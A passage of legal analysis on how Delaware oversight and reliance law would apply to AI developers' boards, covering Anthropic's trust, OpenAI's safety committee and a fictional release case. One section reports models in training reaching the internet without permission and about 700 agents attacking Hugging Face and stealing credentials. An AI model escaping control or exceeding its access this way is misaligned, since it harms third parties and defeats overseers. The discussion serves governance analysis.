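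A company's own safety researchers raise a similar problem if their pay depends on release. Suppose 40% of each researcher's annual bonus is paid only if the model ships by the end of June. The researchers are employees, so the statute does not require them to be independent, and almost every employee has some interest in the company's success. But a bonus tied to one date gives them a direct reason to find the model safe. In Rural Metro, Laster expected directors selling a company to act reasonably to learn how their bankers were paid and what conflicts they had. He was concerned with the same kind of incentive, since a banker paid only if the company is sold has a reason to recommend selling.

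That was a test of reasonableness, and directors who never thought to ask about the bonus would be careless rather than disloyal. At many companies, though, a board committee approves the bonus plan, so the minutes would show that some directors knew about the incentive when they accepted the researchers' conclusions. That knowledge alone probably would not prove bad faith, but it might when combined with a specific warning that the team was rushing its tests.

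### Disagreement and unsettled standards

Experts on AI risk often disagree, and section 141(e) has no rule for choosing between them. For example, the internal safety team may think a model's safeguards are sound, while an outside tester reports that a novice could bypass them in an afternoon. If the directors hear both sides, ask why the results differ and decide that the internal team is right, they have made a business decision, and being wrong would not by itself make them liable.

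Rokas writes in the CLS Blue Sky Blog that directors do not act in good faith if they accept only favourable advice and reject other opinions. This description suits a board that keeps commissioning reports until one supports the release, then files the others away unread. Read literally, it would also cover the board that weighed both reports and chose the favourable one, but that can't be right, because a board has to choose something.

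Managers may also settle a disagreement before the board hears about it. Crystal wrote to Russell objecting to a $50 million guarantee in Ovitz's draft contract. Russell explained that he had misunderstood the guarantee, and Crystal revised his letter. Poitier and Lozano never received the original. The Delaware Supreme Court saw nothing wrong with this, because the objection rested on a real misunderstanding and Poitier and Lozano heard what the revised letter said. If a manager talked a tester out of a sound objection, directors who never learned of it would probably keep their section 141(e) protection, but the manager, as an officer, might be liable.

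Another difficulty is that people who test AI models for catastrophic risks have no settled professional standards. The 1943 statute named certified public accountants, who must pass examinations and hold a licence. AI testers have no comparable qualification, but the statute has not required one since 1987. A director must reasonably believe that the expert is competent, and could base that belief on the tester's published work, earlier tests whose findings held up, or the opinion of other specialists.

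A competent expert may still be unable to answer the board's question. If testers spend 200 hours trying to get a model's help with a biological weapon and fail, that does not show that a more skilled or patient person would fail too. A director who takes their report as proof of safety is relying on a conclusion it does not contain, as Trans Union's board did when it treated a study of financing as an estimate of value. If the directors understand the report's limits and approve the release anyway, the decision to accept the remaining risk is their own, and the business judgment rule is a more natural protection for it than section 141(e).

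### Reports written by AI systems

The statute's list of sources is written for information supplied by people or organisations. Suppose a model reads 50,000 test transcripts and writes a 30-page safety report. If the head of safety checks and corrects the report and presents it to the board, the software is a tool, like a spreadsheet. The report is an employee's, and section 141(e) applies in the usual way.

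If the head of safety forwards the report without reading it, the case looks more like *Van Gorkom*, in which the chairman described an agreement he had never read. The directors might still have the defence if they reasonably assumed somebody had checked the report. If they knew nobody had, a court could well find that they relied on the report blindly.

A director might also question a model directly instead of asking the employee. The model is not an officer or an employee, and it may not be a "person". Delaware's general definition of that word covers individuals, companies and other associations, and does not mention software. No Delaware court appears to have decided whether an AI system can be a person under section 141(e).

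Directors could respond to this problem in two ways. First, the company that supplies the model is a person, so they could rely on its statements about what the model can do reliably, if someone had chosen the supplier with care. But a supplier's general claims about accuracy are not an opinion on the particular report. Second, they could argue that a report saved in the company's files is one of its "records", which directors may rely on without any belief about an expert's competence. That argument is too broad, because it would extend the statute's protection to any worthless document that someone had filed, with the requirement of good faith as the only limit.

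Losing the defence would not make the directors liable, because a stockholder bringing an oversight claim would still have to prove bad faith. Directors who sincerely trusted a model's report would have a good argument against that claim. Losing the defence matters more at a company without an exculpation clause, where directors could owe damages for gross negligence.

An AI developer has a particular reason to be careful, because the model under test, or a closely related one, may write the report. A fault that the tests were meant to find might then also affect the report. Directors whose own researchers have told them this cannot later claim that they were unaware of the possibility. Their reliance on the report would be easier to defend if someone who had independently examined some of the transcripts came to the meeting and could answer their questions.

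## What the law requires of an AI developer's board

As of May 2026, no court had ruled on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI, and none appears to have done so by early December. Any account of what Delaware law requires of an AI developer's board therefore has to draw on cases about companies that made ice cream, cancer drugs and aircraft. The answer also depends on the state where the developer is incorporated and, for Anthropic and OpenAI, on a legal form that none of the companies in those cases had.

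### Which developers Delaware law governs

Four of the five best-known American developers are Delaware companies. The exception is SpaceX, which owns xAI, the maker of the Grok models.

| Developer | Company | Home state | Legal form | Listed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Anthropic, PBC | Delaware | Public benefit corporation | Since November 2026 |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Group PBC | Delaware | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit's control | No |
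| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Yes |
| Meta | Meta Platforms | Delaware | Ordinary corporation | Yes |
| xAI | SpaceX | Texas | Ordinary corporation | Since June 2026 |

Anthropic confirmed that it is a Delaware company in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public. The sale raised $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Alphabet became a Delaware company in 2015 and appears to have stayed there. Meta's board was still acting under Delaware law in October 2026, when it approved a new class of non-voting stock, according to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026). The plan resembles the one that Facebook dropped before the *Zuckerberg* case.

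SpaceX left Delaware for Texas in 2024. The computer maker Dell followed in June 2026 with 97% of the stockholder vote in favor, as Revell reports in *Dell shareholders approve legal move from Delaware to Texas* (2026). Texas changed its company law in 2025. To hold a director or officer of a listed Texas company liable, a stockholder must now prove fraud, intentional misconduct, an act beyond the company's powers or a knowing violation of law. The company may also set a minimum shareholding, as high as 3% of its shares, for bringing a derivative suit. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would be worth $30 billion.

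A stockholder who met any such requirement could still sue SpaceX's directors for knowingly letting xAI break a safety law. Suing them for never setting up a way to hear about AI safety would be harder than in Delaware, because the stockholder would have to persuade a judge that this was intentional misconduct, and Texas has few oversight decisions to go by.

### What public benefit status changes

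Section 365, in the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, requires the board of a public benefit corporation to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

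Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk offered so much more than the company seemed worth that its directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they thought he was the wrong owner. Ortutay, who quotes Gadinis in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), notes that a public benefit corporation might have had to consider more than the price.

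However, the balancing duty is hard to enforce. A director's decision about the balance satisfies their duties if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Owning the company's stock does not by itself make a director interested. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a director without a conflict who fails to strike the balance has not acted in bad faith or disloyally for the purposes of the exculpation clause. That director owes no damages if the company has the usual clause.

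The balancing duty gives people harmed by the company's products no claim against its directors. Anthropic acknowledges in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the public benefit corporation form lets directors consider the public but does not make them directly accountable to it. Only stockholders can enforce the duty, and section 367 requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less.

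This exception has applied to Anthropic since its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 (Euronews, *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut*, 2026). OpenAI's stockholders still need the full 2%. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) values the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI at close to $200 billion, so 2% of the whole company must be worth more than $4 billion.

None of this removes the oversight duty, because the rest of Delaware's corporation law still applies to public benefit corporations. Section 365 protects directors who weigh profit against the public interest, but it doesn't cover directors who have no way of hearing about safety or who knowingly let the company break the law. Section 367 applies only to suits to enforce that balancing. A stockholder with as few shares as Jack Marchand, who held 29, should therefore be able to bring an oversight suit against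 Anthropic's directors.

The directors would probably reply that the suit was really a balancing claim. That reply is strong if the complaint alleges only that they released a model too early to make money. It is much weaker if the complaint identifies a statute the company violated, because under *Massey* a board may not weigh profit against obeying the law.

Public benefit status may make an oversight claim easier to prove. At least every two years, a public benefit corporation must give its stockholders a statement of the objectives its board has set for the public benefit, the standards for measuring progress and the results. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) lists solving the technical problems of AI safety as the first of its five aims. A director who has approved such an aim would struggle to claim not to have known that safety was part of the board's responsibilities.

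### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

A nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the directors of OpenAI's public benefit corporation and can remove them. OpenAI agreed to keep this arrangement in October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object to its restructuring. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments that matter most for oversight:

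- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the stockholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee oversees how OpenAI develops and releases models. It can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release", even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
- The committee's chair, initially the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the nonprofit's board but not the corporation's. He may attend all the corporation's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

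OpenAI made parallel commitments to California in the Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had twice formally requested a model delay, and that its questions had delayed other models.

This is much more than *Marchand* requires, but the committee belongs to the nonprofit, and stockholders in an oversight suit would sue the corporation's directors. Those directors would have to show that safety information reached them. They probably could, because in September 2026 everyone on the nonprofit's board except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. *Not For Private Gain* objects to this overlap because it makes the nonprofit less independent, though it would help the directors in an oversight suit.

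The nonprofit has no stockholders. Delaware's attorney general represents its beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", so she is the person most likely to sue the committee's members for neglecting their work.

An incident in the summer of 2026 shows how the law might apply. In May, according to Not For Private Gain, models that OpenAI was training found a way to reach the internet without permission. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a test of the models but advised that stopping it "was not required". After the models crashed an internal server on 4 July, OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. About 700 AI agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and stole some of its credentials and private code. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models were responsible.

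The staff had several warnings, but no public evidence shows that any reached the committee or the board before the attack. If none did, a red-flag claim against the directors would fail for the same reason as the claim against AmSouth's directors, since a board is not liable just because employees did not pass on bad news. If the directors did hear about the activity in June, they could say they relied on the staff's advice.

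The directors' position is different now that they know what happened. If models escaped again through a similar weakness and the board had done little in the meantime, stockholders could compare the July attack to the Lion Air crash. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation, which is at least the beginning of a response.

Not For Private Gain also criticises the committee for having part-time members with no known staff of their own. That may be a serious weakness, but it would not show bad faith, because nearly all directors are part-time and a committee still counts as one if it is poorly resourced. One scholar told Fortune (2026) that the people guarding OpenAI's mission are not really more constrained than its directors were in 2023, when they dismissed Sam Altman and he returned within days. This is plausible with regard to personal liability, because the committee's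 members have wide powers and face little risk of liability if they use them badly in good faith.

OpenAI has also narrowed the promises that could support a claim. In May 2026 it published a Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. Its older Preparedness Framework commits it to working with outside testers, while under the new one it "may solicit and obtain input". OpenAI could therefore probably skip an outside test without violating SB 53, but it might still mislead the public if it kept advertising the older promise.

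### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created a trust to choose some of its directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) explains that the company wanted a structure that committed it to safety while letting investors profit. The five trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic's performance. Through a single special share, the trust "generally has the authority to elect and remove" a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's registration statement.

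Ortutay describes a more complicated arrangement, in which the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself. Other stockholders elect three more, and the founders have 50.1% of the votes in those elections. The trust nominates the seventh director, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, which he calls "a good governance body, not an AI safety body".

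The oversight duty falls on the directors, and the trust's choosing good directors does not ensure that they hear about safety. A judge following *Marchand* would ask what regularly reaches the board. The trust has some information rights of its own. Before the share sale, Anthropic had to notify it in advance of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026) by loops, a LessWrong user. But notifying the trustees does not count as notifying the directors.

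Anthropic's safety policy is more relevant. Under the October 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Before releasing it, they must send the board and the trust their decision, the report on the model's dangerous capabilities and any outside feedback. The officer also updates the board regularly on substantial breaches of the policy. Anthropic has since revised the policy, but a rule like this, which Blue Bell allegedly lacked, prevents managers from choosing to report only good news to the board.

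Anthropic also tells investors in its registration statement that it is a "controlled company". Nasdaq does not require such companies to have a majority of independent directors, but Delaware's oversight duty has no similar exemption.

The trust may nevertheless protect the directors, in a way its designers probably did not have in mind, because a judge is more likely to let a more independent board decide whether to sue. To sue without the board's consent, a stockholder would have to disqualify four of the seven directors. Two of them, Dario and Daniela Amodei, run the company, so they would probably hear of a danger early. The stockholder would need at least two more, and directors chosen by trustees with no money at stake are hard to portray as beholden to management.

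### Legal requirements and good advice

Delaware law requires an AI developer's directors to make a good-faith effort to have a system that informs them of mission-critical legal risks, to pay attention to what it reports, and to respond to red flags. Nearly everything Anthropic and OpenAI sell depends on their models, so a serious breach of an AI safety law would very probably count as a mission-critical risk for them. It could also count as one for Alphabet and Meta, despite their large advertising businesses, because a company with many products can still have a mission-critical risk, as Boeing did.

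Lawyers and campaigners recommend much more than this, and their advice is easy to mistake for law.

| Measure | Required by Delaware law? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A regular route for safety news to reach the board | Yes, for mission-critical legal risks | Blue Bell's board allegedly had none |
| A response to red flags | Yes, but it need not succeed | TransUnion's directors won although its attempts to comply fell short |
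| A board committee for safety | No | Regular time on the full board's agenda could be enough |
| Directors who understand machine learning | No | Boeing promised expert directors in a settlement, which binds no other company |
| Detailed minutes | No | They are the best evidence of oversight, and gaps in them hurt Blue Bell's directors |
| Outside tests of models | No, unless another law or a binding safety framework demands them | Directors must try to make the company obey such a law |
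| Full-time staff for the safety committee | No | AmSouth's board won with a committee that met quarterly |

California's SB 53 gives directors a source of information that does not depend on the chief executive. A large developer must let employees report safety concerns anonymously and must share these reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, except for anyone a report accuses. Strine observed in *Marchand* that safety regulations are rarely aimed at the board, but this requirement is. If a developer's directors never received such reports and never asked why, a stockholder could plead both a violation of the statute and a gap in the reporting system.

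### Where the first AI suits may come from

The first oversight suit over AI may concern an older law, such as copyright, rather than catastrophic risk. A stockholder needs a broken law and a large loss, and a copyright case can supply both. In 2025, for example, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A stockholder suing over such a payment could cite copyright law and a definite sum, and the judge would not have to decide how dangerous a model was. The hard part would be showing that the directors had known where the books came from.

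Judges will probably decide AI cases on the same question. The leading developers have committees, policies and safety reports, so most reporting-system claims against them should fail. Stockholders will have to look for a particular warning that reached the directors, and the developers' own publications may help. In *Chou*, the company's SEC filings helped show what its board knew. Anthropic now has to file with the SEC too, and Gadinis told Ortutay that he expects to learn much more about the company as a result. A filing that describes an unsolved problem with a particular safeguard would be far more useful to stockholders than a statement that AI could be dangerous, which will be too general to help.

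Judges may also be reluctant to settle scientific disputes about AI risk. Slights did not need to judge whether Clovis's drug worked, because the trial protocol specified how the company had to count responses. A stockholder will have a better chance if the developer crossed a numerical threshold in its own framework than if experts disagree about whether its model is safe.

### A fictional case

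Larkfield is an imaginary AI developer incorporated in Delaware, with annual revenue of $4 billion. Its charter has an exculpation clause, and its board has a safety committee that meets every month.

- **11 January 2027:** Larkfield publishes the safety framework that SB 53 requires. It promises not to release any model that crosses a biological threshold until an outside firm has tested the safeguards. A model crosses the threshold if it raises novices' scores on a harmless laboratory task by more than 20 percentage points.
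- **1 March:** Novices using the new model complete 62% of the task. Novices using only the web complete 35%, so the model has raised their scores by 27 points.
- **3 March:** The head of safety writes to the chief executive that the release must wait for the outside test, which will take six weeks.
- **9 March:** The committee reads a two-page summary. It gives the result and the planned release date, 22 March, and mentions that the head of safety wants the outside test finished first. It does not say how long the test will take. The directors ask whether the test will be done in time, and the chief executive says yes.
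- **22 March:** Larkfield releases the model, with the test unfinished.
- **6 August:** A man uses the model to make a toxin that kills 60 people. Larkfield later pays their families $2 billion.

A stockholder who sued the directors would probably lose. They had a reporting system, heard the warning and asked the right question. Marriott's directors won after managers gave them similar assurances. Larkfield's directors should have checked again before the release, but failing to do so was at most gross negligence, which the exculpation clause covers. The chief executive faces a greater risk of liability because he knew the test could not be finished in time.

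If the summary had also included the test's six-week duration, the directors could have worked out on 9 March that the chief executive's answer was impossible. A judge might then infer that they preferred not to know.

Suppose Larkfield has no safety committee, safety is not a regular item on the full board's agenda, and no rule requires managers to report on it. The directors saw the summary only because the chief executive chose to include it. A reporting-system claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss, as it did in *Marchand* and the first Boeing suit. The summary would not defeat the claim, because Boeing's managers had also told their board about safety when they saw fit. At trial, the directors could argue that the missing system made no difference, since they heard about the problem anyway. The stockholder would answer that a committee that met regularly would have asked for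 the test results before 22 March.

**The objection never reaches the board.** The chief executive deletes the test result and the objection, and writes that "pre-release testing is on schedule". The red-flag claim would fail against the directors but could survive against the chief executive as an officer, as happened at Teligent. But Larkfield's board would probably decide whether to sue him, because directors he had deceived would be hard to disqualify. The head of safety did what *McDonald's* requires by reporting the danger to a superior. An anonymous report under SB 53 might have reached the directors, but a quarterly report could easily have arrived after the release.

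**The board reads the objection and does nothing.** This time the summary includes a plain statement that releasing the model on 22 March would break the framework. The minutes record a discussion of the launch party but none of the test. The red-flag claim would very probably survive a motion to dismiss. As in *Clovis*, the directors' papers contained facts showing a violation, and here the directors needed no scientific training to understand them. If the minutes showed that the directors had approved the release anyway, *Massey* would support a separate claim that they knowingly caused the company to break the law.

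The stockholder could still lose at trial. Larkfield's directors might testify that they had understood the test to be a formality, and the stockholder would have to show that finishing the test would probably have led to safeguards that stopped the poisoner. The directors would have a much better defence, and the case would resemble *TransUnion*, if the general counsel had told them, wrongly but sincerely, that the framework permitted the release.

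**The board relies on an outside evaluator.** An outside firm finishes its test on 19 March and tells the committee that the safeguards work. Managers had given the firm a different version of the model from the one released, so the release broke the framework, but the directors did not know this. They should win under section 141(e), because under *Brehm* the court presumes that they relied on the expert properly, and the stockholder has nothing to rebut the presumption. If the firm had named the version it tested and a director had noticed that it was the wrong one, that director could not honestly have relied on the result.

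**No statute applies.** Suppose Congress has overridden SB 53 without replacing it, so Larkfield's framework is only a voluntary promise, and the directors read the head of safety's full objection and did nothing. The outcome is hardest to predict in this version, though *Citigroup* and *SolarWinds* both favor dismissal. If Larkfield were a public benefit corporation, its directors would also argue that section 365 protects an informed decision about how to balance profit against public safety.

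The stockholder would have better facts than the plaintiffs in Citigroup or SolarWinds because Larkfield's directors, unlike the directors in those cases, had a specific written warning about this model from their own head of safety. Zurn's reference to "serious corporate trauma" could allow such a claim, but Will's requirement of lawbreaking within the company would not. Dismissal still seems somewhat more likely, unless there were evidence that the directors had deliberately avoided learning more, which would bring the case closer to the extreme one Glasscock imagined.

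The stockholder's best course might be to find another law that Larkfield broke. If Larkfield had told customers that an outside firm always tested dangerous models before release, it might have broken federal or state rules against deceiving consumers. The claim would then concern legal compliance again, but the stockholder would have to connect the $2 billion loss to the broken promise and show that the directors knew the company was misleading the public.

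## Whether the law rewards process over understanding

Larkfield's directors would probably win the first version of their case because they had a safety committee, read a summary and asked a question. No judge would need to decide whether they understood what the outside test was for. Results like this support a charge against the oversight duty, which has four steps:

1. Directors are liable only if they made no good-faith effort to oversee the company, however poor the effort was.
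2. Judges infer effort from committees, agendas and minutes.
3. A board can produce all of these without understanding the risk.
4. A board that wants protection will therefore invest in process before understanding.

As a description of Delaware law, this is mostly accurate. The prediction about how boards will behave is harder to establish.

### Effort and quality

AmSouth's directors won even though their reporting system had failed to inform them, and SolarWinds's directors won with a "subpar" one, so the quality of a system matters much less than the attempt. Allen's wording in *Caremark* is a little more demanding. Pomerantz (2023), a law firm that represents stockholders, quotes him as asking whether directors made a "good faith effort to be informed and exercise judgment". A board has not made that effort if it creates a committee without caring whether it learns anything, but it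 probably has if it tries to learn about a risk and fails to understand it.

*Where Is the Care in Caremark* (2025) describes Delaware law as moving between subjective control of directors, which depends on what a director actually knew or intended, and objective control, which depends on what a reasonable director would have done. One dominates at any time, but the other still influences the law. Oversight liability is mainly subjective because it requires bad faith. But a judge cannot see into a director's mind and has to ask what someone who was really trying would have done, so a bad enough oversight system can still be evidence of bad faith.

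Defenders of Delaware law can answer that directors are supposed to do more than the test for damages requires. The law professor Melvin Eisenberg developed the distinction between standards of conduct and standards of review in a 1993 article. A standard of conduct "describes what directors are expected to do", in the words of a Delaware opinion reproduced in Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors*, while a standard of review is the test a court applies when someone sues them. Directors are supposed to inform themselves before deciding, so an AI developer's board should understand a model's dangers well enough to decide whether to release it. The court's test is more lenient because, as Chandler reasoned in *Citigroup*, hindsight misleads judges and fear of liability makes directors too cautious.

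Hill (2013) writes that the gap between the two standards, which scholars call "acoustic separation", is particularly stark for American directors' duty of care. The term suggests that directors hear the strict rule while judges hear the lenient one, though in practice directors' lawyers tell them about both.

The gap also makes it harder to find out what the strict rule requires. *Delaware's Good Faith* (Sale, 2004) argues that the legislature "stifled" the development of the duty of care by allowing exculpation clauses. Stockholders who cannot recover damages for carelessness bring few suits over it, so judges seldom say what a careful board does. Stockholders can still ask for an injunction, but that helps little when they discover an oversight failure only after the harm. As a result, an AI developer's directors can read many opinions about committees and minutes but very little about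 how much a director should understand.

### What judges infer from board papers

Judges rely on board papers partly because directors seldom write down an intention to neglect their duties. In a case about Walmart's opioid sales, Laster wrote, "Sophisticated and well-advised individuals do not formally document bad faith decisions." Shapira (2025) quotes this in *Conceptualizing Caremark* and writes that judges tend to infer that a board was not trying when its records show no discussion of a central risk, when the discussion was superficial, or when the directors uncritically accepted what others told them.

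A committee is therefore not always enough. In *Hughes v. Hu* (2020), the directors of a company that had persistently failed to meet financial reporting rules pointed to their audit committee and outside auditor. The judge looked beyond these "trappings of oversight" and let the claim proceed, because the committee had met only sporadically, under pressure from regulators, and had spent far too little time on the problem.

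Shapira thinks the difference between genuine and cosmetic compliance explains the cases better than the number of deaths does. The claim in *Hughes* survived although it concerned inaccurate accounts, which rarely endanger lives, while a judge dismissed the claim in *Hamrock*, which concerned potentially explosive gas pipelines. On his reading, SolarWinds's board was making a real effort, whereas Boeing's treated the first 737 MAX crash mostly as a public relations problem. His account of SolarWinds is generous, since another judge might have called its cybersecurity committee's work cosmetic.

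Even a judge who could always spot cosmetic compliance would be assessing directors' sincerity rather than their understanding. A board can discuss a test honestly and at length without any member understanding it, and under Shapira's distinction, those discussions would count in its favor.

It has also become harder to expose a board that only pretends to exercise oversight. Shapira argued that access to emails protects against manufactured paper trails, because lawyers can polish the minutes after a meeting but cannot rewrite messages that directors sent at the time. In the first Boeing suit, stockholders had 630,000 pages of internal documents. The Delaware legislature restricted stockholders' access to such documents at about the time Shapira's article appeared in early 2025, and most stockholders will now see only formal board papers before they sue. The charge that the law rewards process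 over understanding is therefore more accurate today than when he wrote.

### Committees and reports without understanding

*Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (Krawiec, 2003) argued that the signs of an effective compliance programme are "easily mimicked". Judges and regulators find it hard to tell whether a programme ever worked, especially after something has gone wrong. A company that profits from breaking the law can therefore reduce its penalties with a code of conduct and some training, and keep breaking the law. Honest companies also buy more compliance than they need, because they would look bad after an accident without it.

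One of her main examples is the federal sentencing guidelines of 1991, which influenced Allen in *Caremark*. Under the guidelines, a court sets a base fine and multiplies it by a number between 0.05 and 4, depending on how blameworthy the company was. An effective compliance programme can reduce the fine by up to 60%. Business groups lobbied hard for this discount, which was missing from early drafts. Only two organisations received it between 1994 and 2001, but in a 2000 survey of ethics officers, 53% said the guidelines had greatly influenced their organisation's commitment to ethics.

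Krawiec reviewed the research on whether such programmes work and found no correlation between the measures the guidelines recommend and reduced misconduct. Other factors seemed to matter more. In one survey, 98.8% of managers ranked support from top management above codes and training as a way to encourage ethical conduct, and 93% said the same of corporate culture. The survey measured managers' opinions rather than their companies' behaviour. A 2002 study she cites, by Marie McKendall and colleagues, tested the guidelines' assumptions using companies' workplace-safety violations and found that less profitable companies had more of them.

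The missing correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Companies often set up compliance programmes after they have been caught, which would make the programmes seem useless even if they helped. A good programme also uncovers violations that would otherwise stay hidden. Codes of conduct and staff training are also different from a board committee that reads safety reports. There is even less evidence on whether such committees reduce violations, and Boeing's experience before and after it created one is inconclusive.

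One objection to the third step of the charge is that reports give directors knowledge. A board that asks for regular reports will eventually receive a warning, and directors who knowingly ignore it risk liability. Process would then make directors understand even if they preferred not to. The objection works well for a plain warning, such as a statement that releasing a model on a certain day would break the law.

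The objection is much weaker for technical information. Suppose directors read in a test report that the model had 30 minutes for each hacking task. A security researcher on the board would see that the model's low score means little, because real attackers could give it days. A retired banker might miss this, and a director who doesn't see a problem can't consciously ignore it. Zurn's 2026 Boeing decision weakens the objection further. As Yim and colleagues point out, she accepted that regular reports of a continuing risk, even of violations lasting several years, might simply show that the system was working.

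This seems to make expertise a legal disadvantage. Slights used the Clovis directors' careers to infer what they knew, and in *Emerging Communications* a telecommunications analyst was held liable when less expert colleagues were not. A developer's lawyers might conclude that the banker would be safer to appoint.

Expert directors face a real but fairly small disadvantage. In *Citigroup*, Chancellor Chandler said that directors do not face a higher standard in an oversight case merely because they are experts. An expert who notices a problem can avoid liability by raising it and pressing for an answer. An expert who honestly missed the problem is worse off, because a judge may infer before trial that an expert must have seen it. That director could then face years of litigation that a banker on the board would avoid.

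### Whether boards put process first

Lawyers' advice gives some support to the prediction that boards will invest in process. After the second Boeing suit failed, Cooley's *Delaware Chancery Reaffirms Challenges In Pleading a Caremark Case* called a documented good-faith effort to use an oversight system "a powerful defense". Goodwin suggested after *Marchand* that managers report problems in a form that "can readily be demonstrated in a court proceeding". It warned that even directors who rely on managers in good faith may be at risk without a record of their own involvement.

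Besides paperwork, Goodwin advised boards to consider whether their members had the background to assess mission-critical risks, and to think about hiring consultants if they did not. However, a lawyer can say with some confidence that good minutes will help in court, but not that a director's course in machine learning will.

Directors also have little time. If a board spends eight hours a year on safety and six of them go on charters, minutes and long slide presentations, it has two left to find out what the tests mean. Shapira answers that paperwork can itself improve what directors know. When compliance staff must write up their findings for the board, they are more likely to uncover violations early enough to stop them.

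He also argues that suits discipline boards even though very few end in a judgment and directors almost never pay out of their own pockets. Directors dislike seeing embarrassing documents in the news and giving evidence under oath, which an insurer cannot do for them even though it can pay for a settlement. Investors and customers learn things from judges' opinions that the company would not have told them, and judges sometimes compare the company with its rivals. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) notes that the settlement spared Mark Zuckerberg from testifying about the Cambridge Analytica scandal. That may have been part of its appeal to him.

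The threat of a suit, however, does not necessarily make boards learn more, because the surest way to discourage one is to improve the formal papers that stockholders see before they sue. Depositions and trials give directors a better reason to understand the risk, since a lawyer can ask them what a test measured and whether they knew its limits, but few cases get that far.

Boards may be overestimating their risk of liability for oversight failures. In *Oversizing Caremark*, Shiman (2025) analysed all the Delaware oversight cases since 1996. He concluded that the duty has changed what boards do, but that judges rarely hold directors liable, and he calls the supposed revolution "more rhetoric than reality". If he is right, fear of liability is pushing boards towards process even though most of them had little to fear.

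### How often claims survive

*Three Lessons From Three Years of Post-'Marchand' Caselaw* (Stuhlmiller and Mammarella, 2022) counts 21 published trial-court opinions on motions to dismiss oversight claims from *Marchand* in June 2019 to November 2022.

| Period | Opinions | Claims that survived | Survival rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 to August 2020 | 9 | 4 | 44% |
| The following two years or so | 12 | 1 | 8% |
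| Whole period | 21 | 5 | 24% |

All five surviving claims involved a regulatory violation. Stuhlmiller and Mammarella, of Richards, Layton & Finger, suggest that the survival rate may have dropped because boards improved their policies after *Marchand*. The decision may also have encouraged stockholders to file weaker suits. The drop may also be due to chance. If the five survivors had been randomly distributed among the 21 opinions, four or more would have been in the first nine about 8% of the time.

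For the years before *Marchand*, Shapira describes "a parade of early dismissals" but gives no comparable percentage. Judges did let some suits proceed, including those in 2013 against the directors of China Agritech, which could not produce any minutes of its audit committee's meetings, and Fuqi, which had stopped funding its audit committee's investigation. The survival rate very probably rose after 2019, but these sources don't show by how much. Since 2022, claims have survived at Walmart, Meta, Teligent, Regions Bank and eXp, and failed at TransUnion, Walgreens, B. Riley and Boeing, but a survival rate can't be calculated from a list of prominent cases.

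Some lawyers think the oversight duty has expanded too far. Stephen Bainbridge, a law professor at UCLA, wondered whether it might "swallow the whole of corporate law", according to the Harvard Undergraduate Law Review's *Red Flags and Caremark*. The Delaware Supreme Court revived oversight claims in a case about the drug distributor AmerisourceBergen, even though a federal court had found after a trial that the company complied with the law. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance calls the grounds for that ruling somewhat technical, but the directors could still have to defend themselves over violations that another court thought had not happened.

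Shapira welcomes the growth of oversight suits but accepts that they have drawbacks, including the hindsight problem that worried Chandler. Inspecting records is expensive, and a stockholder might use the expense to extract a settlement for a worthless claim. Companies can also be penalized for improving. When Boeing created a safety committee after the crashes, the judge in the first suit treated it as a sign that the company had lacked one. Walmart's promise in a 2022 settlement to revise its opioid controls later counted against its directors and officers. A company in that position might prefer paying a larger settlement to promising reforms.

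He thinks the worry about constant growth is exaggerated, because the cases after *Marchand* concerned conduct going back to the early 2010s, before boards had time to adapt. Boeing's directors, who did adapt, won in 2026. The eXp claim survived even though the conduct continued until 2023, but the stockholders alleged that eXp's board had done almost nothing.

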